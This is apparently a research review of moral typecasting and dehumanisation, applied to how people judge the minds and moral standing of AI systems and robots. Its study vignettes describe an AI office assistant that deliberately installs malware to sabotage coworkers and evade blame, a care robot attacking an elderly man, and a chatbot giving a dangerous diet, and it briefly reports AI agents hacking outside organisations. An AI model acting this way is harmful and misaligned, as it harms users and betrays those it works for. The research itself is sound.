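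*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the falling-glasses study with 8,002 participants and found the same pattern as Gray and Wegner. Participants held the man more responsible than the child by 0.95 standard deviations, and expected the child to feel more pain than the man by 0.62 standard deviations. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, keeps a catalogue of replications that lists no other attempt to repeat any of the 2009 studies.

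This study was one of the least informative to repeat, because people think that small children understand less than adults and hurt more easily, and neither belief has to cause the other. The studies that could separate typecasting from common sense, such as those with the coffee and the flights, still need large replications. In *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, a plan for a larger set of replications, Xiao called the original studies underpowered and criticized them for relying on single rating questions.

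### Critics and replies

*Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (Arico, 2012) makes two objections. One is that the data may reflect confounding differences between the characters, such as their personalities, rather than typecasting. The walkout story is open to this objection because both men did the right thing by walking out, but Jeffrey went first. Anyone who inferred that he was tougher would expect him to mind the coffee less. The flight study partly addresses this, because Jeffrey takes the lead there too, but someone who cheats a restaurant may also seem more callous or thick-skinned than someone who picks a flight.

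Arico also objects that the dyadic definition of morality is too narrow, since some moral matters don't involve one person doing something to another. Gray and Schein (2012), in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies*, defend the dyad against such counterexamples by comparing it to people's idea of a bird. Most people picture something small and feathered that flies, but this picture is a loose template that allows for exceptions such as penguins. Gray and Schein call the search for a missing agent or victim *dyadic completion*. For instance, the more immoral people think flag burning is, the more they think it harms a victim.

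This is a reasonable reply to the charge of narrowness, but it doesn't address the problem of confounded characters. It also weakens the case for typecasting, because if the dyad is only a loose template, observers can probably accept someone as both agent and patient, just as they accept penguins as birds.

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) later made the template more precise. It defines harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, and argues that all moral judgment revolves around harm in this sense. *Volkswagen moral psychology*, a critical post on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, compared this claim to the impressive figures that Volkswagen gave for its diesel engines. Typecasting doesn't require all moral judgment to revolve around harm. Even if some wrongs have no victim, people might still typecast the parties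 in cases that plainly have one.

Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, object to how Gray and Wegner measured agency. Most of the 2009 questions were about blame, praise, responsibility or intention, and people can blame someone who acted on impulse, without planning. Their first study instead used the seven agency capacities from the 2007 survey. Sixty Americans rated the agency of a man called John at 5.95 out of 7 when he gave to charity, 5.06 when he worked in a shop and 3.35 when he mugged people. Khamitov and colleagues interpret the mugger's lower rating as dehumanisation, the denial of human mental qualities, which is a rival account of how people see wrongdoers.

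The result refutes the idea that doing harm makes someone look like a more capable agent in every respect. Part of the drop is unsurprising, because the seven capacities include self-control and telling right from wrong, and few people would credit a mugger with much of either. The result also doesn't show whether people think a mugger feels less pain, which is the half of typecasting that matters most for sympathy.

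The other half, that suffering makes someone look less like an agent, fits the evidence poorly when the agent does something good. In *Good deeds and hard knocks*, Robbins, Alvear and Litton (2021) described a woman called Jane who often helped strangers, for example by giving up her subway seat. If being a victim reduces perceived moral agency, people should praise Jane less when they learn that her parents abused and neglected her. In two studies with 348 and 400 participants, people praised her more when her parents had been abusive than when they had been loving (by 0.45 and 0.39 standard deviations). Typecasting counts people who receive kindness as patients too, so a loving childhood is not a neutral comparison. A third study therefore compared the abused Jane with a Jane whose childhood went unmentioned, and people still praised the abused Jane more.

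Robbins and colleagues suggest that people see good behaviour as harder, and so more admirable, for someone with a painful past. They note that both this explanation and typecasting imply less blame for a wrongdoer who has suffered. Studies of blame alone therefore can't separate the two.

### What typecasting predicts for a machine

Typecasting makes three predictions about the chatbot that recommended a near-starvation diet.

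1. **Competence alone should not reduce sympathy.** The woman's sister should pity a chatbot that plans trips brilliantly as much, or as little, as one that plans them badly.
2. **A good or bad deed should reduce sympathy.** The chatbot should seem less able to suffer after it gives someone a dangerous diet than after it books a hotel. It should also seem less able to suffer after it recognises the signs of a stroke in a user's messages and persuades her to call an ambulance.
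3. **A human victim should make the machine look more like an agent.** The sister should see more intention in the chatbot if the woman follows the plan and breaks her wrist than if she reads the same plan and ignores it.

The first prediction matters because people already grant machines some ability to plan and remember. The 2009 results suggest that not every kind of agency reduces sympathy, so improving a chatbot's abilities need not make it harder to pity. The evidence for this comes mainly from the story about the flights.

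The stroke case tests the second prediction better than the diet case. A drop in sympathy after the diet could come from anger or dehumanisation, but neither would explain a drop after the chatbot had saved someone's life. An experimenter would also have to ask participants how much blame or praise the chatbot deserves, as Gray and Wegner did for Jeffrey. Someone who regards the diet plan as a malfunction, like a wrong turning from a satnav, does not see the chatbot as a moral agent, so typecasting would not predict a change in sympathy.

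The third prediction is less definite because the machine is rarely the only possible agent. After the accident, the sister could instead see the company, its engineers or the woman herself as the agent. Schein and Gray's definition requires an intentional agent, and most people would find it easier to attribute intentions to an executive than to a chatbot. Dyadic completion therefore implies that the sister will look for someone to hold responsible, but she may not choose the machine. She is more likely to choose it if she hears only about the chatbot and its user, so an experiment should vary whether the story mentions a company. It should also measure perceived intention separately from blame, since people may blame everyone involved more when the injury is worse.

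Gray and Wegner's method of comparing two targets would need to change before researchers used it to study how people see machines. Suppose participants read about two chatbots, one of which gave dangerous advice, and say which would suffer more if a user shouted at it. Participants who think neither can suffer would answer "Can't decide", as would those who think both would suffer equally.

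## Fourteen AI systems compared with animals, objects and people

Typecasting predicts that people will see a machine differently after it does something good or bad. To test this, researchers first need to know how much mind people see in machines that have done nothing in particular. The 2007 survey included only one machine, Kismet. Ladak and colleagues asked about 14 AI systems, including ChatGPT and Siri, along with 12 other entities, from a plate to an adult human.

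### How the survey worked

Of the 1,108 Americans who completed the survey, Ladak and colleagues kept the 975 who passed all four attention checks. Each participant saw 13 of the 26 entities in random order, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each.

Three of the fourteen AI systems were chatbots: ChatGPT, the companion app Replika, and Wysa, which offers mental health support. Four were robots: the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the four-legged industrial machine Spot, the humanoid Sophia, and the robot puppy Jennie. Two were game-playing programs. AlphaZero plays chess and Go, and Meta's Cicero plays Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate with and deceive each other. The other five were a Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software, the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the image generator DALL-E, and AgentGPT, which breaks a goal into smaller tasks and carries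 them out.

Participants answered eight questions about each entity on scales from 0 to 100, two for each of four ratings. For agency, they judged how capable the entity was of making plans and exercising self-control. For experience, they judged how capable it was of feeling pain and pleasure. For moral agency, they rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity, and how much moral concern it deserved.

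| Rating | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Rock, 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Plate, 3.64 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla, 54.58 | Plate, 9.33 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | Rock, 11.74 | 95.39 |

Scores near the bottom of these scales are partly noise, since participants gave a dinner plate an average of 9 out of 100 for moral agency.

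### Little feeling, some responsibility

Participants gave the AI systems more agency than experience, as the 2007 results would suggest, but little of either. On agency, Cicero scored highest of the systems, level with a chicken. Every system scored below an ant, although respondents in 2007 had placed Kismet above a chimpanzee. On experience, even Jennie scored far below the ant, the lowest-scoring animal.

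The gap between the two ratings varied by system. It was only 5 points for Jennie but more than 22 for Cicero, which had the most agency and less experience than Jennie. A researcher who asks about "AI" in general gets some average of these gaps, which depends on the systems people have in mind. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29 per cent of US adults named chatbots as the technology the term first brought to mind, and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction.

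ChatGPT ranked in the middle of the 14 AI systems for agency. Its experience rating was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's, and its moral agency rating from a cat's. Participants thought it deserved slightly more moral concern than a rock, a plate or a hard drive, but far less than an ant. If the woman's sister sees the diet chatbot as these participants saw ChatGPT, she will hold it about as responsible as she would a cat and hardly pity it.

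Moral ratings were higher than mind ratings, especially for moral agency. The self-driving Tesla was rated as high in moral agency as the chimpanzee, and the only non-AI entities rated higher were the adult human and the corporation. Wysa, Sophia and Replika were the next highest AI systems, above every animal except the chimpanzee.

Moral patiency was also higher than perceived experience, so participants had some reason other than pain and pleasure to object to harming these systems. The four that scored highest, Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the Tesla, all have physical bodies. Participants may have been thinking partly of damage to someone's property, though Ladak and colleagues concluded from a further analysis that this was unlikely to explain the results. Participants saw almost no mind in the river but gave it much more moral concern than any AI system, perhaps because people and animals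 depend on it. A high moral patiency rating therefore doesn't always mean that people think something can suffer.

### More feeling went with more blame

Jennie's scores look like a trade-off between doing and feeling, because the puppy had the least agency of the 14 systems, the most experience and the most moral patiency. But one unusual robot can't show whether people who see feeling in a machine hold it less responsible. Ladak and colleagues examined this with a regression, a formula that estimates one rating from others. They fitted it to nearly 6,900 ratings of the AI systems:

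predicted moral agency = 31.54 + 0.28 × agency + 0.26 × experience

For Jennie, this gives 31.54 + (0.28 × 21.85) + (0.26 × 16.87), or about 42.0. If someone sees the same amount of agency in Jennie but rates its experience 20 points higher, at 36.87, the prediction rises by 0.26 × 20, or 5.2 points, to about 47.2.

Participants who saw more capacity for pain and pleasure in the AI systems also tended to see more moral agency in them, and experience mattered about as much as agency did. If feeling and blame simply traded off, those who saw more feeling would have seen less moral agency. Gray and Wegner did find a trade-off of this kind with a human target, as their participants held a man more responsible for a car theft when he was less sensitive to pain.

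In a second regression, for moral patiency, experience had a weight of 0.43 and agency 0.20. People who thought a system was better at planning and self-control were therefore slightly more concerned for it. This is consistent with typecasting, which does not predict that competence alone reduces sympathy.

The positive link between experience and moral agency is harder to reconcile with typecasting, but it isn't decisive, mainly because nobody manipulated how much feeling participants saw in a system. Someone fond of robot puppies might rate Jennie highly on every scale without believing that its feelings make it responsible for anything.

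The regression does deal with a simpler version of this problem. If one participant answers 10 to every question and another answers 40, ratings of feeling and blame will be correlated even if neither participant sees any connection between the two. Ladak and colleagues gave each participant a separate baseline, which removes much of this effect but doesn't account for a participant feeling generally warm towards some machines and not others.

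The estimate also depends on which data go into the model. When Ladak and colleagues fitted a regression to all 26 entities, the weight of experience was only 0.10 for AI systems, so the same 20 points would add 2 points to Jennie's moral agency instead of 5.2. For the animals, people and objects, the weight was −0.01. A simple trade-off between experience and moral agency would require a strongly negative weight, which neither group has, but the strength of the positive relationship for AI systems remains uncertain.

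Agency and experience together explained about 11 per cent of the variance in moral agency, so two people who see the same mind in a machine can still disagree widely about its responsibility. The relationship in the 14-system model is nevertheless clearly positive, with an estimate of 0.26 and a standard error of 0.02.

The moral agency scale also has only two questions, neither of them about blame, punishment or praise. Someone could answer that it would be very wrong for a self-driving car to hit a pedestrian and mean only that it would be terrible if this happened. Most importantly for typecasting, the systems in the survey had not done anything, so the ratings show which machines people think could be responsible, but not how a particular harm changes the feelings people attribute to the machine that caused it.

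### Why the best planner was not the most responsible

Participants saw more agency in Cicero than in any other AI system, but they rated its moral agency above only Roomba's and AlphaZero's. The regression predicted that Cicero would score between 44 and 47 points on moral agency, above Jennie, but participants rated Jennie higher.

Perceived mind can't account for most of the differences in moral agency among the 14 systems. If one system had the highest average scores for both agency and experience, and another had the lowest for both, the first regression would predict a difference of only 8 points in moral agency between them. The actual difference between the Tesla and the Roomba was 31 points.

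Ladak and colleagues suggest that the missing factor may be the kind of harm a system could do. A self-driving car can kill someone, and a mental health chatbot can give disastrous advice to a person in crisis, but Cicero can do little more than upset the people it plays against. Participants had read that it could use "deceptive strategies", which would be alarming in a therapist or a driver but are part of playing Diplomacy well. AlphaZero and the Roomba, the only systems rated lower than Cicero on moral agency, are also fairly harmless.

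This explanation fits the Tesla and Cicero well, but not Sophia. Participants read that the humanoid robot could hold simple conversations, give speeches and make human-like gestures, none of which is especially dangerous, and still gave it one of the highest moral agency ratings. They also saw more feeling in Sophia than in most of the other systems, so its human appearance may have mattered more than any harm it could do.

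Ladak and colleagues offer two other explanations. When a complex system causes harm, it can be hard to tell which human is responsible, so people may blame whatever was closest to the event. People also dislike machines making moral decisions and may judge machines more strictly for making them. The survey results can't show which of these explanations is right because the survey did not vary the possible harm separately from a system's other features. A researcher could vary only the harm by describing the same planning program to all participants, but telling half that it schedules chess tournaments and half that it schedules organ transplants.

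Cicero's low score is also less puzzling if agency has two parts, as the studies by Malle and by Weisman and colleagues suggest. The two agency questions were about planning and self-control, which a game-playing program might seem to have a lot of. Neither was about telling right from wrong, so participants could easily think that Cicero is good at strategy but has no moral sense.

### Like a corporation, but less so

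Ladak and colleagues compare AI systems to corporations because participants rated the two similarly. Participants rated both the corporation and AI systems in general higher on agency than on experience, and higher on moral agency than on moral patiency. By contrast, they rated most of the animals high on experience and cared more about how these animals were treated than about what the animals might do wrong.

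The comparison suggests that if AI systems come to seem more capable, people may treat them as they treat companies, expecting them to answer for harm without worrying much about their welfare. Ladak and colleagues also point out that people see charities and businesses differently. People might come to see a mental health chatbot like Wysa as similar to a charity, and a hard-bargaining program like Cicero as similar to a business.

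However, only the pattern of the scores was similar. Every AI system scored far below the corporation on agency, moral agency and moral patiency. Ladak and colleagues had warned that developers might escape responsibility if people saw as much moral agency in a chatbot or a self-driving car as in a company, but their participants did not come close to doing so, even for the Tesla.

The corporation also scored higher than every AI system on experience, although a legal entity cannot itself feel pain. Participants may have been thinking of its employees, which could also explain why they gave it moderate moral concern. An AI system has no employees who could suffer when someone harms it. If this explains the difference, making AI more capable would bring its perceived agency closer to a corporation's without giving people the same reason for sympathy.

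The descriptions may have affected the comparison too. Participants read that a corporation could "own assets, incur liabilities, and sell stock" just before they judged how responsible it could be. Nothing in the descriptions of the AI systems suggested that they could owe anybody anything. Nguyen and colleagues explain that under current American law, an AI system cannot be a defendant or compensate a victim. Some participants may therefore simply have been reporting a legal difference they already knew about.

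### Newer systems and current attitudes

Ladak and colleagues presented their study in April 2025, so its participants rated systems that are now old. AgentGPT, a program that breaks a goal into subtasks, was the closest system on the list to the AI agents of 2026, but it was more limited. Nguyen and colleagues mention that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' computer systems in 2026. The public has changed too, with about half of US adults using AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center.

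Even so, there is no good evidence that the gap between perceived agency and experience has narrowed. The closest thing to a repeat of the 2025 study comes from the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which mock jurors answered the same four questions about agency and experience, on the same scale, for the AI systems they use themselves. Two-thirds of them gave zero for both pain and pleasure. If the rest gave an average of 25 points, the overall average would be about 8.5, well within the range of the 14 older systems.

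The jurors' two agency ratings, planning and self-control, correlated at only about 0.43, compared with about 0.85 for pain and pleasure, based on the reliability that Nguyen and colleagues report. The two agency ratings agreed much more closely in the 2025 study, which covered a wider range of entities. When people are all thinking about chatbots, many seem to believe that a system can plan well without being able to control itself, or the reverse. A single agency score for current AI therefore hides a difference between perceived planning and self-control that may matter for blame.

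Banks and Li also found a clear gap, and the agency scores they recorded were higher, relative to the scale, than those of any AI system in the 2025 study. This may not mean that views have changed, because their longer list of capacities included memory and communication, which people readily attribute to machines.

Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes, a group that made up 27 per cent of the adults they screened. Sixty per cent agreed that AI can think and reason, 42 per cent that it makes moral judgments, and 36 per cent that it cares about their well-being. Agreement rose steeply with use.

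| AI use | Can think and reason | Makes moral judgments | Cares about my well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| Moderate | 54% | 36% | 29% |
| High | 76% | 58% | 53% |

Heavy users were more than four times as likely as light users to say that AI cares about them. But they were also much more likely to say that it can think, so the difference between the first and last columns stays between 21 and 25 points. If using AI more changes people's minds, it seems to increase both beliefs by a similar number of points. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already believe AI cares about them have a good reason to talk to it more.

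Caring is also an imperfect measure of experience. A man might say his chatbot cares about him because it asks how he slept, without believing it could feel pain. A researcher would have to ask him about suffering to find out whether he would pity the chatbot.

Surveys about sentience come closer to this, but their results depend heavily on the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) defined sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, and found that only 10 per cent of Americans said ChatGPT was sentient. Someone who suspects that ChatGPT is slightly aware can report "some degree" of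 experience in the first study and still answer no in the second.

Belief in sentient AI does not seem to have grown over the short period with comparable figures. The Sentience Institute, which has surveyed Americans since 2021, found that perceptions of mind in AI rose between 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 20 per cent of respondents thought that at least some existing AI systems were sentient. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a figure of 17 per cent for late 2024, with another 38 per cent unsure. The 2024 responses are two years old, so they can't show how people have reacted to the agents of 2026.

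Pauketat and colleagues also give a reason to think the 2025 ratings were too low. They put the same questions to a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people and to 1,510 people from Prolific, the online platform where Ladak and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both recruited their participants. The Prolific group had more contact with AI but saw less mind in it, scoring 40.6 on an index of mind perception against 45.6 for the national sample. They also showed less moral concern for AI, and only 11 per cent thought that sentient AI already existed. Differences in age, income, politics and exposure to AI did not explain the gap in mind perception, so researchers can't easily correct for it. The general public may therefore see somewhat more mind in ChatGPT than the 2025 participants did, but the index combines planning and feeling into a single score, so it cannot show which of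 the two accounts for the difference.

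## What wrongdoing does to a machine's perceived mind

Two sets of experiments directly tested whether wrongdoing changes the mind people see in a machine, which the 2025 survey could not show. In one, a care robot attacks an elderly man, and in the other, a chatbot sabotages the office where it works. Both compare the wrongdoer with a similar machine that behaves better.

### Typecasting against dehumanisation

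Moral typecasting and dehumanisation theory both predict that a wrongdoer will seem less able to feel, but they make opposite predictions about agency. In Gray and Wegner's theory of moral typecasting, people see both villains and heroes as agents. Khamitov and colleagues take this to mean that a mugger should seem better at planning, thinking and controlling himself than a man who has done nothing remarkable. Dehumanisation theory predicts that he should seem worse at all three.

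The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two ways of dehumanising people (summarised in Vaes and colleagues, 2026). One is to liken them to animals and deny that they are rational, civil or morally sensitive, and the other is to liken them to machines and deny that they have warmth, emotions or depth. People seem to dehumanise criminals in both ways. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013), participants in Australia and the United States read about offenders such as a fraudster and a child molester. Participants who thought an offender was "mechanical and cold, like a robot" also tended to think he lacked self-restraint "like an animal". Those who dehumanised him more also wanted a harsher punishment.

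Bastian and colleagues argue that blame and dehumanisation go together, although one might expect people to blame a dehumanised criminal less, as they would an animal that can't control itself. If the same is true of machines, a robot's crime could make it seem more mindless, and people could still want to punish it.

People can also see less agency in companies that do harm. In one of the six studies by Khamitov and colleagues, participants rated a fictional cigarette maker's agency at 4.79 out of 7 when it sold light cigarettes with a lower risk of lung cancer, and at 4.03 when it sold harsh ones with a higher risk. In another study, participants saw less agency in a mugger who robbed someone for fun (3.26) than in one who needed money for food (3.79). They wanted to punish him much more when the victim was their own mother than when it was a gang member, but this made no difference to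 the agency they saw in him. People therefore seem to infer low agency from senseless behaviour rather than deny it to justify punishment. The wish to punish did raise the mugger's score on a scale of animal-like and robot-like qualities, so it may affect other parts of dehumanisation.

The two theories make these predictions about how people see someone who does harm or good, compared with someone who has done neither:

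| Theory | Wrongdoer's agency | Wrongdoer's experience | Helper's agency | Helper's experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral typecasting | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Dehumanisation | Lower | Lower | No prediction | No prediction |

Both theories predict that people will see a wrongdoer as less capable of experience, so that result doesn't favor either one. A change in how much agency people see in the wrongdoer, or in how they see a helper, can distinguish the theories.

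Here, dehumanising a robot means only that people see less mind in it than they otherwise would. The psychologist Paul Bloom has objected, in a passage that Phillips discusses, that if thinking someone evil counts as dehumanising him, then so does attributing any serious fault to him. The objection also applies to robots, because a participant might give a violent robot a low score for understanding right from wrong just to express disapproval.

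### A care robot attacks an elderly man

*Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) reports three experiments about a robot and an elderly man who falls. Swiderska and Küster studied robots as victims separately in *Seeing the mind of robots* (2020).

In the first experiment, 125 people read about a care robot that, when a man tripped, either attacked him or failed to support him. Participants rated the attacking robot lower on agency, by a little under half a standard deviation, and lower on consciousness, but their ratings of experience did not differ significantly. They thought the attack was much worse than the failure to help (2.42 against 4.38, where 1 is extremely wrong and 7 is extremely right). Some participants also read about the robot's internal states, but this made no significant difference.

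The lower agency fits dehumanisation better than typecasting. However, participants did not clearly see the attack as intentional. On a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), they rated the attack 2.86 and the failure to help 2.40, a difference that was not significant. If they thought the robot had malfunctioned, they had reason to doubt that it could plan and control its actions, which was one of the agency questions, so they may have rated its agency lower without dehumanising it.

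In the second experiment, each of 112 participants saw pictures of the robot attacking the man with a club, reaching out to him as he fell, or not responding. Gray and Wegner measured moral agency as distance from the midpoint of a scale of blame and praise. One could do a similar calculation here using how right or wrong participants thought each robot's behaviour was.

| Robot | Rightness of behaviour | Distance from midpoint | Intention | Experience |
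|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 2.08 | 1.92 | 5.89 | 2.67 |
| Reaches out | 5.21 | 1.21 | 4.71 | 3.39 |
| Does not respond | 3.59 | 0.41 | 4.92 | 2.42 |

This time participants thought the attack was deliberate, but their agency ratings for the three robots did not differ significantly. Typecasting predicts that the unresponsive robot, whose behaviour was the least morally extreme, should seem the most able to feel, but participants gave it the lowest experience rating. Dehumanisation theory fits the results little better, because it predicts that the attacking robot should score below the unresponsive one, and it scored slightly above. The only clear differences in experience were between the helpful robot and each of the other two.

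Swiderska and Küster suggest caution about this result because the helpful robot's facial expression may have looked like fear. Participants might have seen more feeling in it because of its face rather than its good intentions. The unresponsive robot was also not entirely neutral, since it stood by while a man fell. An overall test of the three ratings of mind (experience, agency and consciousness) narrowly missed statistical significance.

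The attacking robot did score highest on a separate activity scale, which used words such as "vigorous", "willful" and "energetic" (4.87, against 4.13 for the helpful robot and 4.05 for the unresponsive one). Based on typecasting, one might expect this kind of agency in a villain. Swiderska and Küster attribute the higher score to the club, and note that observers can see activity directly but have to infer planning or memory.

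The third experiment didn't involve a club. Instead, 129 participants watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked the man in the back or ran over as he started to fall and knelt beside him. Participants rated the kick as highly intentional (6.30 out of 7, against 4.52 for helping), whether the agent was a robot or a human. Malfunction is therefore a much less likely explanation than it was in the first experiment.

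Participants rated the kicker below the helper on every measure of mind. Judging by the reported test statistics, the gap was nearly 0.9 standard deviations for agency, about 0.7 for consciousness and about 0.5 for experience. Swiderska and Küster found no sign that these gaps differed between robots and humans. Overall, the robot was rated close to the human in agency (4.35 against 4.50) and far below only in experience (2.91 against 5.32). By contrast, Americans in the survey by Ladak and colleagues rated every AI system below an ant in agency. A humanlike figure that runs to an old man's side may simply look more capable than a chatbot described in two sentences.

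This is the strongest evidence in the paper against typecasting's claim about agency. The kick was a more extreme moral act than the help (2.39 points from the midpoint of the rightness scale, against 0.89), so under typecasting the kicker should have seemed more of an agent. But the experiment had no neutral version, such as a robot walking past a man who doesn't fall, so we can't tell whether the kick lowered the mind people saw in the robot or the help raised it. The picture experiment suggests that the help raised it, at least for experience.

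Participants also reported how uneasy, unnerved or creeped out the agent made them feel. The robot scored 4.18 when malevolent and 2.84 when benevolent, and the human scored 4.87 and 2.47. (These figures appear with the picture experiment in the paper, but they must come from the animations, since the pictures had no human agent.) Unease is a negative feeling about a wrongdoer, but it is not resentment and is compatible with Strawson's objective attitude.

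Participants thought the elderly man was more likely to suffer when he appeared with a human (6.09) than with a robot (5.68). Swiderska and Küster conclude that the same injury seems worse when a human inflicts it, perhaps because harm from a lesser mind matters less morally. However, each average combines the man who was kicked with the man who was helped, so the difference may have little to do with injury. Their explanation also fits poorly with the other ratings, because participants saw about as much agency, consciousness and intention in the robot as in the human.

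### A chatbot sabotages its office

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, gave 1,404 Americans a story about an office assistant, which was a chatbot or other AI for some participants and a human for the rest. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software before an important deadline so it can blame the damage for falling behind. This disrupts its coworkers' work, and many get into trouble for performing poorly. In the neutral version, it follows standard procedure to download specialised software, and work continues as usual.

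Study 1 had 720 participants, and its unnamed assistant was either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. Study 2 had 684 participants and called the assistant Ezal, a name that people in a pilot study found neither very human nor very machine-like. Participants in both studies rated the assistant and the wider group it belonged to on scales from 1 to 7.

*Negative moral agency* was the average of six ratings of how likely the target was to do bad things, such as breaking the law against an authority's orders. *Positive moral agency* covered good deeds, such as saving someone in danger. *Moral patiency* was agreement with six statements about how the target should be treated, for example that it deserves respect. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the average after the neutral act, then the average after the sabotage.

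| Target | Negative moral agency | Moral patiency |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: the chatbot | 2.63 → 4.53 | Unclear |
| Study 1: the human assistant | 2.67 → 5.30 | Unclear |
| Study 1: chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 → 3.93 | 3.82 → 3.45 |
| Study 1: human assistants in general | 2.67 → 3.49 | 5.89 → 5.53 |
| Study 2: Ezal, an AI | 2.38 → 5.17 | 4.89 → 3.64 |
| Study 2: Ezal, a human | 2.70 → 5.58 | 6.45 → 4.76 |
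| Study 2: AIs in general | 2.51 → 3.61 | 4.28 → 3.65 |
| Study 2: humans in general | 4.05 → 4.15 | 6.59 → 6.34 |

Two cells are unclear because the paper is inconsistent. According to the text, the chatbot's moral patiency fell in Study 1, but the averages given rise from 3.23 after the neutral act to 3.45 after the sabotage. Three of the four averages in that passage are identical to those for chatbot and human assistants in general, so they look like a copying error. The paper's table of statistical tests supports a fall, because the sabotage effect listed there (F = 115.20) is far larger than the printed averages could produce. If the ratings were about as spread out as in Study 2, the tests imply that moral patiency fell by roughly 0.6 points for the chatbot and 1.4 for the human.

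The text and the results also conflict on which assistant participants judged more harshly. The text for Study 1 describes a larger rise in negative moral agency for the chatbot, but the averages rose by 1.90 for the chatbot and 2.63 for the human. These averages closely reproduce the reported test statistics, so the mistake is probably in the wording. The discussion of Study 2 describes the AI as losing more moral patiency than the human, but the results show that it lost less (1.25 against 1.69). Going by the numbers, neither study shows that people judged an individual AI more harshly than a human for the same sabotage.

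In Study 2, negative moral agency rose almost as much for the AI (2.79) as for the human (2.88). Similarly, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame* that blame rose when an agent broke a norm, and that the increase did not differ between humans and machines.

These results don't settle the dispute over agency, because Manoli and colleagues did not ask whether the assistant could plan, remember or control itself. Their questions about negative moral agency were closer to measuring whether people thought it would misbehave again, and people naturally expect more bad behaviour from a saboteur. They also expected less good behaviour, with positive moral agency in Study 2 falling from 4.71 to 3.16 for the AI and from 4.97 to 2.70 for the human.

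Typecasting treats villains and heroes as equally strong moral agents, so it may be fairer to add the two scales together. The AI's total rises from 7.09 to 8.33 out of 14, and the human's from 7.67 to 8.28. The totals also rise in Study 1, by about 1.0 for the chatbot and 0.5 for the human. These increases are the closest result in these studies to the gain in moral agency that typecasting predicts. They could also mean only that people learn more from one act of sabotage about the harm an assistant might do than about the good it won't do.

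### How one AI's sabotage affects the others

In both studies, participants who read about the AI's sabotage also thought worse of AIs that had nothing to do with it. In Study 1, they expected more wrongdoing from chatbot assistants in general and thought these assistants deserved slightly less moral concern. Sabotage by a human assistant lowered opinions of human assistants in general by about as much. In Study 2, the sabotage lowered opinions of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but it lowered opinions of humans in general much less when Ezal was human.

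Manoli and colleagues call this difference a double standard. But even after the sabotage, participants expected less wrongdoing from AIs in general (3.61) than from humans in general (4.15). AIs started with a better reputation than humans and lost part of it. Humans had less to lose, and one more dishonest office worker is unlikely to change people's view of humans in general.

The difference between humans and AIs is also less complete for moral patiency than Manoli and colleagues suggest. They report that the 0.25-point fall for humans in general was not significant, but their test pooled the ratings of humans with the much more varied ratings of AIs, which made a small change harder to detect. Each of the two averages for humans has a standard error of only 0.05, so a gap of 0.25 is unlikely to be chance. Moral concern probably fell for humans too, but by less than the 0.63 points it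 fell for AIs.

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as all alike, as they tend to see members of any group they don't belong to. Everyone knows many different humans, including themselves, so they don't generalise from one human to all the others. This would explain why the spread among humans stopped in Study 2, where the group was all humans rather than just personal assistants. But Study 2 also named the assistant and had participants rate both humans and AIs, so it can't show which of the three changes mattered.

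Evidence suggests a broader pattern that includes ordinary mistakes. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 experiments about government welfare programmes, in which people generalised more from an algorithm's failure than from a human's. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* also reports four experiments in which AI errors affected people's views of other AIs more than comparable human errors affected their views of other humans. This was apparently because people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors.

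Some of this generalising may also be reasonable. Unlike two human assistants, two office chatbots may be copies of the same model, in which case a fault in one is good evidence of a fault in the other. None of these experiments told participants whether the other AIs came from the same company or used the same model. If people are reasoning about shared faults, the injured woman's sister should become more suspicious of chatbots built on the same model as the one that recommended the diet, but not of the program that steers her robot vacuum. If she is suspicious of both, she is treating AIs as a single group.

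Because judgment of one AI spreads to others, an AI can also lose moral concern without having done anything. Typecasting does not obviously predict this, since in Gray and Wegner's experiments a person standing next to a moral agent seemed more like a patient. But those bystanders were separate individuals, and participants judging AIs may have seen the other AIs more as the saboteur's accomplices than as bystanders.

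### What is left of each theory

Wrongdoing does not seem to make people see more agency in a machine, if agency means planning, remembering and self-control. The violent robot never scored significantly higher on these than the robots it was compared with, and in two of the three experiments it scored lower. The results fit typecasting better if agency means energy and intention. Participants saw the attacking robot as the most active of the three robots pictured, and they saw violence as more deliberate than help in both the pictures and the animations. This second definition is also closer to what Gray and Wegner measured in 2009, when they asked mostly about intention and responsibility.

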